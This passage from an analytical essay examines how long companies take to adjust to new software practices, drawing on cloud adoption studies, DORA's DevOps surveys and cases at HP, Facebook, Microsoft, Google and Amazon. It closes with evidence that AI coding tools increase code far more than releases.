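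American data show the same slow start. Nicholas Bloom and Nicolas Pierri, economists at Stanford, tracked more than a million US firms and found that the share using the cloud rose from 0.3 percent in 2010 to 7 percent in 2016, according to *Cloudy with a chance of disruption*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Their numbers are lower probably because they measured use differently. They also found that adoption was highest among firms with fewer than 25 employees, lowest among those with about 100, and in between for those with 500 or more. Young firms adopted the cloud faster than old ones. By contrast, large, established firms had been the first to adopt personal computers and e-commerce.

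### Whether young firms gained sooner

*Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2024) used US Census Bureau records to study which manufacturing plants benefited from outsourced computing. It followed more than 26,000 plants a year from 2006 to 2014 and related each plant's sales to its spending on outsourced computing, controlling for its labor, materials, energy, equipment and other technology. Outsourced computing includes cloud services, but the Census data don't separate them from older kinds, such as paying another company to run a computer facility.

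Plants up to five years old gained from outsourced computing, but older ones on average did not. For a young plant, 1 percent more spending was associated with about 0.007 percent higher sales, with other inputs held fixed. The average young plant spent only around $20,000 a year on these services and had sales of $30 million, so doubling the spending would be associated with nearly $150,000 of extra sales. I expect some of that reflects better management at the plants that bought more.

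Jin and McElheran checked for this in several ways, including comparing each plant only with itself over time, and still found the gain for young plants.

Young plants showed no detectable benefit until after 2009, which fits the view that earlier services weren't ready for serious business use. The benefit shrank as plants aged and was indistinguishable from zero by about age 11. Returns on computers that plants owned, by contrast, rose until a plant was 18 to 20 years old.

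British evidence supports this. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2023) used differences in when fiber broadband arrived to separate the effect of the cloud from differences between the firms that buy it and those that don't. Young firms that adopted the cloud increased their revenue, employment and productivity, while older firms grew no larger and had weaker productivity gains. An earlier version, which ITIF (2019) summarizes, estimated the effect on young firms' employment growth at 13 percent a year.

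Both studies compare how much firms gained, but neither measures how long they took to adjust. Jin and McElheran suggest that young plants gained more because they didn't know how much computing they would need, and renting let them change the amount cheaply. They favor this explanation over the ideas that young organizations adapt faster or had no old systems to replace. In industries where demand was especially uncertain, even older plants gained from outsourcing. New plants owned by established companies also gained, but only in industries new to the parent. If this explanation is right, the cloud happened to suit young businesses, and a lab's youth is only a weak reason to expect it to adjust quickly to a different tool.

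### Slow people or a large rebuild

Someone who expects labs to adjust quickly could object that Netflix is a poor comparison. On this view, its engineers learned the cloud quickly, but the move took years because they had to rewrite software and wait for, or build, services that Amazon didn't yet sell. This view is supported by the one-day course, the repeated database changes, and the lack of gains among young plants before 2009.

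Two later migrations led by the same manager, Raj Patel, also support it. Pinterest, whose software already ran on an older version of Amazon's cloud, moved to the newer one in six months. Symantec, a security company founded in 1982, had 27 data centers and many programs not designed for the cloud. Patel told Increment that the challenges there were about five times as great. But Symantec also had a more rigid hierarchy and more skeptics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software. Even at Pinterest, Patel had to win over engineers team by team, because a migration offered many of them no obvious benefit.

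The objection is weaker for ordinary firms. Moving e-mail to the cloud doesn't require a company to rewrite its own software, and the services were mature long before 2025. Yet nearly half of European firms bought no cloud services that year. Some will have had good reasons, such as cost or confidentiality, but neither a large rebuild nor immature technology can explain most of the delay.

For Netflix, I think the objection is mostly right about the cause of the lag.

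The rebuild still counts as part of the lag because it produced most of the benefit. Moving the old program to the cloud unchanged would have been much quicker, but Netflix would still have had a fragile program, running on rented machines.

A tool that needs no migration should therefore greatly shorten the first two stages. A technical company can put a coding agent to work on its existing code within days, whereas Netflix needed about two years to move most of its traffic onto AWS. The length of the later stages depends on how much the company has to redesign to get the benefit. Keeping the old approvals and release schedule would be like a forklift migration. Redesigning them might still take less time than Netflix's redesign did, because agents can do some of the work.

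Early adopters can't easily avoid the risk of having to rebuild when they outgrow a tool. Netflix outgrew the SimpleDB database within about two years. AI models change faster than databases did, so a lab's managers have some reason to put off a rebuild even if their staff could learn the new tool in a day.

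## How continuous delivery and DevOps spread, 2009 to 2025

By the end of its move to the cloud, Netflix had stopped coordinating software releases centrally and let each team release when it was ready. This way of working is known by two overlapping terms, continuous delivery and DevOps. Continuous delivery means keeping software always ready to release by automating how it is built, tested and deployed. DevOps, short for development and operations, means that the people who write software and the people who run it share tools and responsibility. Both mostly require people to change how they work, and the engineers who developed the methods explained them in public. Their spread is therefore a fair test of how long software teams take to reorganize when they have the skills and can copy the method for free.

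### What a team has to change

A hypothetical team finishes ten changes a week and releases its software once a quarter. Each release contains about 130 changes, and a finished change waits an average of six or seven weeks before customers can use it. In the last weeks before a release, people stop writing features and test everything by hand, then pass the software to a separate operations group, which installs it and deals with any problems. If one change in a hundred has a serious fault, 73 percent of releases contain at least one such fault (1 − 0.99^130), and the engineers have to search 130 changes to find it.

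If the same team releases every working day, each release has two changes, and 98 percent of releases contain no serious fault. The team still introduces as many serious faults as before, a little over one a quarter. But it has only two changes to check when it looks for the cause, and undoing the release takes only one other change away from customers.

Daily releases are impractical if people do all the work by hand. Say that each release takes 30 hours of testing and 10 hours of installation. Four releases a year take 160 hours, but 250 would take 10,000, which is about a year's full-time work for five people. The team therefore has to write tests that run automatically on every change, and scripts that build and install the software the same way each time. Developers have to merge their work into the shared code every day or so, which engineers call continuous integration, and split large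 features into pieces small enough to release safely. Someone also has to decide who responds when the site fails at night. If only the operations staff do, they have good reason to refuse daily releases, so developers usually share responsibility for running the software they write.

Adopting one of these practices without the others does little good. Automated tests don't get new features to customers sooner if the company still releases quarterly, and a team that released daily without tests would keep breaking its product.

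### Flickr's talk and the 2010 book

The best-known early description came from John Allspaw and Paul Hammond, who worked at Flickr, a photo-sharing website owned by Yahoo. On June 23, 2009, they told a conference in California that Flickr deployed its whole site about ten times on a normal day. Data Center Knowledge (2009) said the talk had generated the most buzz that week, and posted the video. Flickr already had 3 billion photos, according to their slides, *10 deploys per day* (Allspaw and Hammond, 2009).

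The slides also describe the usual quarrel, in which developers blame the machines and operations staff blame the code. Operations staff refuse changes because the site keeps breaking unexpectedly. Because they always refuse, nobody tells them anything, which leads to more unexpected breakages.

Allspaw and Hammond proposed changing the job of operations. As dev2ops' *10+ Deploys Per Day* (2009) paraphrased them, operations exists to enable the business, and since a business needs change, operations staff should make change less risky by making it smaller and more frequent. Code Maven's *10+ Deploys Per Day* lists the practices they recommended: automated server setup, one version-control system for developers and operations, building and deploying in a single step, and a log of who deployed what and when. Hammond (2009), in *Dev and Ops Cooperation at Velocity 2009*, described the aim as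 making a lot of changes without breaking the site too often.

Allspaw wrote in Kitchen Soap's *Deployment is just a part of dev/ops cooperation, not the whole thing* (2009) that by December some people were calling this kind of cooperation "Dev/Ops" and Europe had already had a conference on it. He was pleased that deployment had become a rallying point but thought cooperation involved much more. In 2010, Jez Humble and David Farley published *Continuous Delivery*, a book-length account of the engineering. Any software team could then look up what to do, so 2010 is a reasonable starting point for measuring the industry's lag.

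### How DORA measures software delivery

Most of the evidence on what happened next comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), which Humble founded with the researcher Nicole Forsgren and the author Gene Kim. They began surveying software professionals in 2013, and DORA became part of Google Cloud in 2018. All three founders advocated the practices they studied, and several companies that sold DevOps tools helped sponsor the 2018 survey.

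DORA's *Accelerate* (2018) uses four measures of how well a team delivers software. The right-hand columns give the typical answers of the best and worst groups that year.

| Measure | Meaning | Elite | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases its main application | Several times a day | Weekly to monthly |
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing a change to running it for users | Under an hour | One to six months |
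| Time to restore service | Time to recover from an outage or other incident | Under an hour | A week to a month |
| Change failure rate | Share of changes that degrade service or need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |

The first two measure speed and the last two measure stability. The best teams did well on both, which counts against the common belief that releasing faster means breaking more. By 2025, DORA had narrowed the recovery measure to failures caused by a deployment and added a fifth measure, the share of deployments made only to repair something in production.

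DORA reported in 2018 that elite teams recovered from incidents 2,604 times faster than low performers, but its calculation counted a month as 5,040 hours, which is seven months. With a month of 730 hours, the ratio is about 450. The gap is still very large, but such ratios are imprecise because they depend on the midpoints of very wide answer categories.

Elite teams were also 1.53 times as likely to meet or exceed their organization's goals, such as profit or customer satisfaction. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring output. But each respondent reported both the team's delivery and the organization's success, and a prosperous company can more easily afford good engineering, so the figure is weak evidence that the practices caused the success.

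### How far the practices had spread

The share of DORA's respondents rated high or elite fell from 48 percent in 2018 to 43 percent in 2019, even though the elite share rose from 7 to 20 percent. In 2018, DORA included the elite group in the 48 percent it rated as high performers. In 2019 it counted the two groups separately, with 23 percent in the high group. The trade press treated the growth of the elite group as rapid progress, as in DevClass' *Number of ‘elite’ DevOps organisations triples in a year, says DORA* (2019).

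Results from later surveys fluctuated just as much. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2021* (2021), elite and high performers together made up two-thirds of respondents. In 2022, no elite group emerged. The share of low performers rose from 7 to 19 percent that year, according to *Latest DORA Report From Google Surfaces Raft of DevOps Challenges* (2022). The elite group returned in 2023. It seems unlikely that software teams improved so much by 2021 and then lost the skill within a year.

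A more ordinary explanation for the swings is that DORA's groups can change in number and boundaries with every survey. DORA uses cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar answers, rather than a fixed standard. The typical elite team of 2018 needed less than an hour to get a change to users, while the 2023 figures in DZone (2023) allow an elite team up to a day. Low performers in 2021 deployed less than once in six months, whereas in 2018 and 2023 the low group included teams that deployed at least monthly. The share of low performers in 2021 was small partly because the bar for escaping that group was much lower.

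Respondents also select themselves. DORA recruits them through mailing lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, then asks them to share the survey. It acknowledged in 2018 that this probably limits the sample to people who know about DevOps and may already practice some of it. More than a quarter of that year's respondents worked in a DevOps team, up from 16 percent in 2014. The share among all software workers was presumably smaller.

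The raw answers are easier to interpret than the groups. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) and published how often their organizations deployed software.

| Deployment frequency, 2025 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| On demand, several times a day | 16.2% |
| Between hourly and daily | 6.5% |
| Between daily and weekly | 21.9% |
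| Between weekly and monthly | 31.5% |
| Between monthly and every six months | 20.3% |
| Less than every six months | 3.6% |

In 2025, sixteen years after Flickr's talk, about one respondent in six worked somewhere that deployed as Flickr had. More than half deployed less than once a week, and almost a quarter less than once a month. Getting a finished change to users took more than a week for 44 percent of respondents and less than an hour for only 9 percent. Lead times under an hour had been typical of the elite 7 percent in 2018. The 9 and 7 percent figures aren't strictly comparable, because some elite teams in 2018 were slower than that, but they provide little evidence that such short lead times spread rapidly.

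The survey's self-selected sample over-represents enthusiasts, so it should overstate how common the practices are, and the true share of slow teams was probably higher. Still, teams had made real progress. In the foreword, Kim recalls that just over a decade earlier, deployments could involve hundreds of manual steps, and teams dared to attempt one only once a year.

All this weakens the idea that having technical staff is enough for a firm to adjust quickly. DORA's respondents are mostly engineers, and the methods concern their own daily work, yet many still did not use them a decade and a half after the instructions became public.

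### Why half-automated teams do more work by hand

In its 2018 survey, DORA asked how much of certain kinds of work people still did by hand. The share did not fall steadily from the low-performing group to the elite group, as we would expect if automation simply reduced manual work.

| Share of work done by hand, 2018 | Low | Medium | High | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing server configuration | 30% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
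| Testing | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Deployment | 30% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Approving changes | 40% | 75% | 30% | 10% |

Medium performers did more testing and approving by hand than low performers. The previous year's survey had found a similar pattern for deployment and approvals. DORA interprets this as a J-curve. A struggling team first automates whatever is easy, and these quick wins lift it into the medium group. Changes now arrive faster and need more testing, which people do by hand. The team also runs into technical debt, old shortcuts in the code that make every later change harder. As the system becomes more complicated, the organization adds manual checks and layers of approval, and work slows down. Teams that keep improving their tests and code eventually get past this stage, and their productivity jumps.

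This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the imaginary team with quarterly releases automates the 10 hours of installation but not the 30 hours of testing, and starts releasing monthly. Its manual work rises from 160 hours a year to 360. Customers get improvements three times as often, but the engineers feel that automation has made their lives worse, and a manager who looks only at hours might cancel the project.

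In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' J-curve, measured productivity dips because some investment isn't counted. DORA's teams have a different problem. They have built only part of the new system, and the unfinished part creates extra work. A lab whose agents wrote changes faster than its people could approve them would have the same problem as DORA's teams, even if it spent little time reorganizing.

DORA's evidence for the curve is weaker than its explanation, because the survey compared different teams at one moment instead of following the same teams over time. Some medium performers may have had many manual approvals for years without improving. Medium performers also did better than low performers on most other measures. They recovered from incidents within a day and spent 40 percent of their time on new work, compared with 30 percent in the low group. The survey therefore supports a rise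 in manual work partway through the change, but not a fall in output.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) states that a new process almost guarantees an initial fall in performance. DORA says it consistently finds this with continuous delivery, and it expects the same with AI tools. The report doesn't quantify how long the fall lasts, which we would need to know to estimate the adjustment lag.

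### HP's printer software

The LaserJet division of Hewlett-Packard (HP) is a case with a documented start, end and result. It employed 400 people in the United States, Brazil and India to write firmware, the software built into printers and scanners. In 2008 the division was holding up the whole business, because new products had been waiting years for firmware. When marketing staff brought a long list of ideas, the engineers told them to choose two for the next six to twelve months. Spending more, hiring and outsourcing hadn't helped, according to Humble in Continuous Delivery's *Evidence and case studies*.

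The division's leaders set out to make developers ten times as productive. They wanted a single body of firmware for all devices, less repair work before each release, and less time spent planning. The engineers adopted continuous integration and invested heavily in automated tests. Testing firmware normally requires a printer, so they wrote a hardware simulator that let the tests run on ordinary computers. They also let developers reproduce failed tests at their own desks.

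After three years, the division reported these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Total development cost | Down about 40% |
| Number of programs under development | Up about 140% |
| Development cost per program | Down 78% |
| Resources for innovation | Up eightfold |

The first three figures roughly agree. Spending 60 percent as much on 2.4 times as many programs cuts the cost of each by 75 percent, close to the reported 78. With a 78 percent cut, a dollar paid for about four and a half times as many programs as before. This is well short of the tenfold target but far larger than most gains that firms report from new tools.

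Humble attributes the gains to continuous delivery and a more flexible approach to planning and managing programs, but the effects of these are hard to separate from everything else that happened. In O'Reilly's *Real-World Agile Results*, a chapter from the HP team's own book, the team writes that it changed almost everything in its architecture, process and development environment. Moving to a single firmware codebase would probably have saved a lot of money by itself. The people describing the project also either led it or promote the method, and groups that tried the same thing and failed have less reason to publish their results.

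The three-year figure is probably more reliable than the percentages, but it includes work that a later company could have skipped. Gary Gruver, who directed engineering on the program, recalled in a 2020 comment on the publisher IT Revolution's website that HP had built most of its tools itself because few were for sale yet. Netflix had built its own cloud tools for the same reason. Even with bought tools, though, HP would still have had to write its tests and redesign its firmware, and Humble stresses that the savings depended on a large and continuing investment in testing.

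*Continuous Delivery Sounds Great, but Will It Work Here?* pairs HP with a second case from an industry with much older technology. Suncorp, an Australian financial group, ran its insurance business on mainframes, the large central computers that many banks and insurers still use. It built automated tests around them and extended the tests to its new online channels during the first year of a program to simplify its systems. Staff then fixed faults in hours or days, where large companies typically take weeks. The group reduced 15 life and personal insurance systems to two and expected the whole simplification to save $225 million in 2015. Although the tests helped, most of that saving presumably came from closing old systems.

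### Teams with little need to release often

A team may deploy infrequently because its users don't need frequent releases, rather than because it is slow to adjust. A printer's owner has no use for daily firmware updates, and an insurer's accounting staff may prefer software that changes twice a year. The teams that write such software gain little from frequent releases, so their managers may be right to ignore continuous delivery. If many of the slow teams in DORA's surveys are like this, the surveys overstate how far firms lag in adjusting.

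DORA's results partly support this. In 2025 it sorted respondents into seven profiles, and 15 percent fell into the one it calls "stable and methodical". These teams made good products with little burnout, although they delivered changes more slowly than average. The 2018 survey gives less support. About 5 percent of teams deployed only every one to six months and used the extra time for testing. Their changes failed 16 to 30 percent of the time, less often than for low performers but more often than for medium performers, who deployed at least monthly. The cautious teams also took one to six months to recover from a failure, longer than any other group. DORA attributes this to the size of their releases, which makes faults difficult to trace.

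A firm's industry only partly explains how well it delivers software. In 2018, DORA found high performers in both heavily regulated and unregulated industries, and cited the bank Capital One, which reported deploying 50 times a day.

A team can also benefit from being ready to release without releasing often. HP's firmware group got its savings from automated tests and continuous integration, and would have got most of them even if customers never updated a printer. Deployment frequency alone can't identify such a team. Recovery time and failure rates are better guides, since hardly anyone benefits from software that fails often and stays broken. In 2025, about 43 percent of respondents needed more than a day to recover from a failed deployment, and 38 percent reported that more than 16 percent of their changes caused problems. A few of these teams may run internal tools that can be down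 overnight without much harm, but most would probably have gained something from practices that had been public for fifteen years.

The reply's strongest point is that the industry's average may not apply to AI labs. That average includes an unknown share of companies that are slow to adopt a new way of working because they have little to gain from it. A lab racing its competitors is more like HP's firmware group in 2008, which took three years to change how it worked even though it had skilled engineers, its leaders' backing, and a whole business waiting for its work.

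## Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon: companies that built their own tools

HP's firmware group had skilled engineers, but HP's business was selling printers. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon are closer to AI labs, because they depend on their software, compete hard, and write many of the tools their engineers use. If these traits shorten the adjustment lag, the companies should have quickly changed how they worked. People who worked there have described five such changes in enough detail to date them.

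| Change | Start | General use | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook releases its website continuously | April 2016 | April 2017 | 1 year |
| Microsoft moves Windows to Git | About 2015 | May 2017 | About 2 years |
| Google's teams write automated tests | 2005 | March 2010 | About 5 years |
| Amazon splits one program into services | 2001 | By 2006 | About 5 years |
| Microsoft's Developer Division adopts three-week cycles | 2005 | 2011 | About 6 years |

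In most of these cases, the company reorganized its work as the tool came into general use, because it was adopting a new way of working. The exception is Windows, whose engineers switched tools but kept the structure of their code.

### Continuous releases at Facebook

In 2012 Facebook already released its website daily, and hundreds of engineers made thousands of changes a week, according to Facebook's *Release engineering and push karma* (2012). By 2016 it had thousands of engineers and three releases a day. Engineers merged changes into the main code line, then asked for 500 to 700 of them a day to go into the daily releases. The rest went out once a week, in a batch of up to 10,000. The release team decided it couldn't keep coordinating this by hand, according to Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale*.

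In April 2016, Facebook began switching to releases straight from the main code line. The team tried the new system on half of the company's employees, then on 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of the site's traffic. In April 2017, it switched the remaining servers in three days. From then on, tens to hundreds of changes went out together every few hours, first to employees, then to 2 percent of the site, then to everyone. If a new feature caused trouble, engineers could usually turn it off without removing its code.

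The change took only a year largely because Facebook could improve its existing automated tests and release tools rather than invent new ones. Most engineers had little to learn, since they were already merging their work into the main line. Fortune (2017) reported that the techniques were typical of start-ups a fraction of Facebook's size. Flickr had described something similar in 2009, so by that measure Facebook was eight years late. But its old system had worked well enough until about 2016, and Facebook had less to gain from switching earlier.

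Facebook published no figure for how the change affected output on the website, but it did for its mobile apps, which went from a release every four weeks to one every week. Between 2012 and 2016, output per mobile engineer stayed constant, whether Facebook counted lines of code or the number of changes. The mobile teams grew fifteenfold over roughly the same period, so more frequent releases may have prevented a decline in output per engineer.

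### Moving Windows to Git

Around 2015, Microsoft decided to replace the many development tools that its divisions had built for themselves. The most heated argument was over version control, the software that records changes to code and lets people combine their work. Microsoft chose Git, a free system widely used elsewhere, without reaching a consensus, according to *Scaling Git (and some back story)* (2017) by Brian Harry, the Microsoft vice president responsible for developer services.

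Git normally copies a whole project and its history to each engineer's computer. Windows had about 3.5 million files, which took up 300 gigabytes in Git, so many ordinary commands would have taken between half an hour and several hours. Microsoft first considered splitting the code into small projects, but after 20 years of growth the parts depended on each other too heavily. It then spent six months trying to link many small projects into one large one, but gave up. Early in 2016 it started again with a system that fetched a file only when an engineer needed it.

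Once this worked, people switched quickly. A few hundred engineers were using it in February 2017, and about 2,000 more switched to Git over a weekend in March. By mid-May, about 3,500 of the 4,000 Windows engineers had moved, as Harry reported in Microsoft's *The largest Git repo on the planet* (2017). The number of changes they submitted across the old and new systems stayed roughly steady throughout. This measures activity, not output, but it gives no sign of the dip in a J-curve. Harry's group had made most of the complementary investment beforehand, so the Windows engineers lost little working time.

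Some engineers were unhappy, mainly because some common commands took 10 to 15 seconds and were getting slower. The teams that hadn't yet moved had deadlines to meet and were looking for a convenient time to do it. Competition might delay reorganization at a lab in the same way.

Microsoft shortened this lag by altering its tools. A company that could not modify Git would have had to split up its code or stay with its old system. But Microsoft still needed two years, and the Windows code was as hard to split up afterwards as before, though Harry thought that closely related code was sometimes better kept together.

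### Google's campaign for automated tests

In 2005, most of Google's developers knew little about unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) or were hostile to them. Bland, who helped run the campaign to change this, described it in *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (2014). The usual objections were "My code is too hard to test" and "I don't have time to test". He thought Google's money and talent could even be an obstacle, because success made people believe everything was already going well.

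The complaint about time was partly fair. Google's central service for running tests couldn't keep up with the company's growth, so developers waited longer and longer for results. The delays made tests less useful, which discouraged developers from writing them. Developers who had never written tests also tended to write code that was hard to test.

The campaigners were volunteers who used the fifth of their time that Google allowed for side projects. They had little funding and no authority over other teams. From 2006 they posted one-page lessons in the company's toilets. They also set three levels for teams to work through, starting with installing the tools, then requiring tests with every change, and finally having tests for most of their code. A full-time group joined them from late 2006 until early 2009, and usually sent at least two people to work with a team for three months. Bland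 wrote that results varied between teams and that the effect on productivity was hard to measure.

In March 2010, Google introduced a central service across the company. Within minutes of any change, it ran every test the change could affect, and a team could set it up by filling in one short web form. After that, nearly every team reached the third level.

Bland credited both the service that ran tests and the volunteers who had spent five years getting teams to write them, and his account doesn't separate their effects. The timing is consistent with Google's engineers having mostly been waiting for a decent tool, but the service couldn't help a team that hadn't written any tests. Teams in the program often reported completing more changes relative to bugs and emergency releases, though Bland gave no figure for the company as a whole.

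### Shorter release cycles at Microsoft's Developer Division

Microsoft's Developer Division, which makes Visual Studio, a tool for writing software, once took nearly four years to produce a new version. Sam Guckenheimer, who joined in 2003, described in *Lessons Learned at Microsoft Developer Division* (2012) how units of about 60 people played "schedule chicken". Each unit hid its own delays because it assumed that another would be late, giving it time to catch up. Shortly before the first test release of the 2005 version, the division had 30,000 known bugs that it had put off fixing.

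Before starting on the next version, the division set aside time to clear these bugs and to repair or discard unreliable tests. At the same point in the next cycle, it had about 2,000 bugs, and the whole cycle took half as long. This is the clearest measured result in any of the five cases. The division achieved it by making the complementary investment first, which delayed the start of new features.

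The improvement didn't last, because many managers changed jobs after the 2008 version shipped and their confident successors skipped the clean-up period. The automated tests still passed, but they checked the features of 2005 and missed faults in newer ones, so teams kept breaking each other's code. The division recovered after some delay, in time for the 2010 version. While developing the 2012 version, all its teams worked in three-week cycles, and from September 2011 it also updated an online service for customers every three weeks. More than 3,500 engineers contributed to each version.

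People who were there disagree about how long this took. In IT Revolution's *The 10 Year Microsoft Journey* (2014), Guckenheimer described a ten-year transformation. Boer, in *Our Journey to Agile in the Microsoft Developer Division*, described a two-year journey from shipping every three years to shipping every three weeks. Boer was probably counting only the last stage, after the division had cleared its old bugs and repaired its tests.

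The work continued after 2011. In late 2013, a launch caused an outage because hardly anyone knew that one part of the service had a fixed capacity. By 2018, according to *How Microsoft Does DevOps* (Harrison, 2018), the team behind the service had replaced most of its slow tests, which operated the product's screens, with quick ones that could run on every change. It also capped open bugs at four per engineer, so a team of ten with more than 40 had to slow down and fix some in the next cycle.

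Making its own tools both helped and hindered the division. It could try out ideas years before customers got them. It organized its planned work in a hierarchy from the 2005 version on, although the product didn't properly support this until 2010. But its new team software had to work alongside five older in-house systems for jobs such as tracking bugs and building code. An ordinary company that had bought its tools would probably have had fewer homemade ones to replace.

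### Amazon's move to separate services

Killalea, who joined Amazon in 1998, recalled that it sold only books then and that its website was one program running on five servers. Its software read and changed the company's databases directly. If 50 programs looked up a customer's address in the same table, anyone who rearranged the table had to update all 50. Every team also worked on the same application and had to coordinate each release with the others, according to All Things Distributed's *Modern applications at AWS* (2019).

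That May, a group of senior engineers proposed fixing this by dividing the software into services. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, later published their proposal in All Things Distributed's *The Distributed Computing Manifesto* (2022). Each service would manage its own data and answer requests from other programs, which could no longer access the data directly. The address service could then rearrange its table without affecting the 50 programs, as long as it answered their requests in the same form. The engineers warned that Amazon could end direct access only gradually, because it was used by a mass of small scripts that practically ran the business. They also expected all developers to need a "significant mindset shift".

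*A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, a 2006 ACM Queue interview, describes how Amazon rebuilt its software. The company had focused for years on enlarging its databases, but by 2001 its main program could not grow any further. Over the next five years, Amazon replaced that program with hundreds of services, more than 100 of which helped build the front page. It also reorganized its staff so that each service had one team that designed, built and ran it.

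Vogels said that Amazon could now introduce services quickly and that their quality had improved, but he gave no measurements. Amazon also hadn't worked out how to test hundreds of services together while many teams were changing them, a problem the new design had created.

The five years in the table run from 2001 to the interview, so Amazon may have reached general use somewhat earlier. Counting from the proposal gives eight years. Amazon's engineers had worked out the main parts of the solution by 1998, so a lack of technical insight can't explain much of the delay.

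### What made the longer changes slow

At Facebook and in Microsoft's Windows division, a central team did most of the work by changing shared systems, so other engineers could keep writing code much as before. At Google, Amazon and Microsoft's Developer Division, each team had to rework its own code or give up familiar habits, which a central team couldn't do for them.

Microsoft's two cases allow a fairer comparison because they come from the same company and involved similar numbers of engineers. Both groups had technical staff and could alter their own tools, so those advantages don't explain why one change took about two years and the other about six. A more likely explanation is how much people had to change in their own work.

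Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The two quick changes began around 2015 or 2016 and the three slow ones in 2005 or earlier, so the quick ones may have benefited from better tools and more published advice. This can't be the whole explanation, since many teams in DORA's 2025 survey still released less than once a month. These cases, like HP's, are also mostly success stories, and a sample that included failures would probably show longer lags.

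How long each change appears to have taken also depends on the starting date. Facebook's year leaves out the time it had already spent building its tests and release tools, while Google's five years include the time it took to build the service that finally made testing easy. A company that began where Google stood in March 2010 might have needed only a year to release continuously. A lab's lag will likewise depend partly on what it had already built when coding agents arrived.

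Letting agents submit changes to code that already has good tests resembles Facebook's change, and could take a lab months. Deciding what agents may do unsupervised is more like the changes at Google and Amazon, although agents that write tests would weaken the complaint that nobody has time to write them.

The four companies were also much larger than the early AI labs, which had a few hundred employees. Size matters most when someone has to help teams one at a time. At three months per team, a pair of Google's full-time helpers could work with four teams a year. Five pairs could cover a lab's 20 teams in a year, but a company with 1,000 teams would need 250 pairs. A company can outgrow the advantage of being small before it finishes a change, though. Amazon's website ran on five servers when its engineers proposed the new design, and the company had more than 55 million active customer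 accounts by the time it finished.

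## Ordinary companies and AI coding tools

Software developers took up AI coding tools much faster than companies had taken up the cloud or continuous delivery. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used one, came out in June 2022. Sev (2026), in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, reports that 90 percent of respondents to DORA's 2025 survey used AI at work and more than 80 percent felt more productive. Even allowing for DORA's enthusiastic sample, the tools came into general use within about three years. The amount of finished software has increased far less than the amount of code.

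### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records of the developers' work from 2022 to 2026 with internal data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on when each developer started using AI. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files and run tests while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a whole task and return a pull request.

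Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. A comparison with non-adopters in the same month would have been misleading, because many of those apparent non-adopters were using AI privately. The matched developers had been about equally active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. Matching on the adoption date matters because people often try a new tool when they start a burst of work, and the burst could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. As a further check, the researchers ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

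Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of related changes) by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to about 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The effect was much larger for lines of code and much smaller for finished software.

| Measure | What it counts | Output with all three generations, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
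| Lines of code | Lines written | 17.3 times |
| Files | Separate files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | Saved bundles of changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Separate bodies of code worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Numbered versions offered to users | 1.3 times |

Interactive agents alone increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Autocomplete increased releases by 10 percent. These two generations of tools account for nearly all of the rise in releases, so autonomous agents had added little to it.

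Some of this shrinkage may come from how the data measure output. Agents can write verbose code, which inflates the first row, and a release today may contain more than one did in 2022, which would make the last row too low. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues partly avoided the problem of counting releases by measuring whether people used the new software. They collected monthly data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, less at Google, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four, and a growing share never found even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people take a long time to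 discover good ones. The data don't show which, and only the second explanation implies that more of the benefit is still to come.

### How a bottleneck absorbs the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which software passes through a chain of stages. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what goes into a release. Suppose AI multiplies the material arriving at one stage by *A*, while people put in the same effort there as before. The stage's output then grows by the factor

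$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here *θ* is how much the stage initially depends on incoming material. With *θ* = 0.5, 1 percent more code raises output by about half a percent. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily additional code can make up for a shortage of human effort, such as too few reviewers. If *σ* is close to zero, output depends on whichever is scarcer, code or human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* = −3.

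With that estimate and an illustrative *θ* of 0.5, doubling the code that reaches reviewers raises their output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 percent. If the reviewed changes then pass through another stage of the same kind, the gain from unlimited code falls to 10 percent. A tool that helps near the end of the chain can therefore be worth more than a far more powerful one at the beginning. In the model, agents help only up to the pull request stage. In the data, the increase drops steeply just after that stage, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.5 times as many projects.

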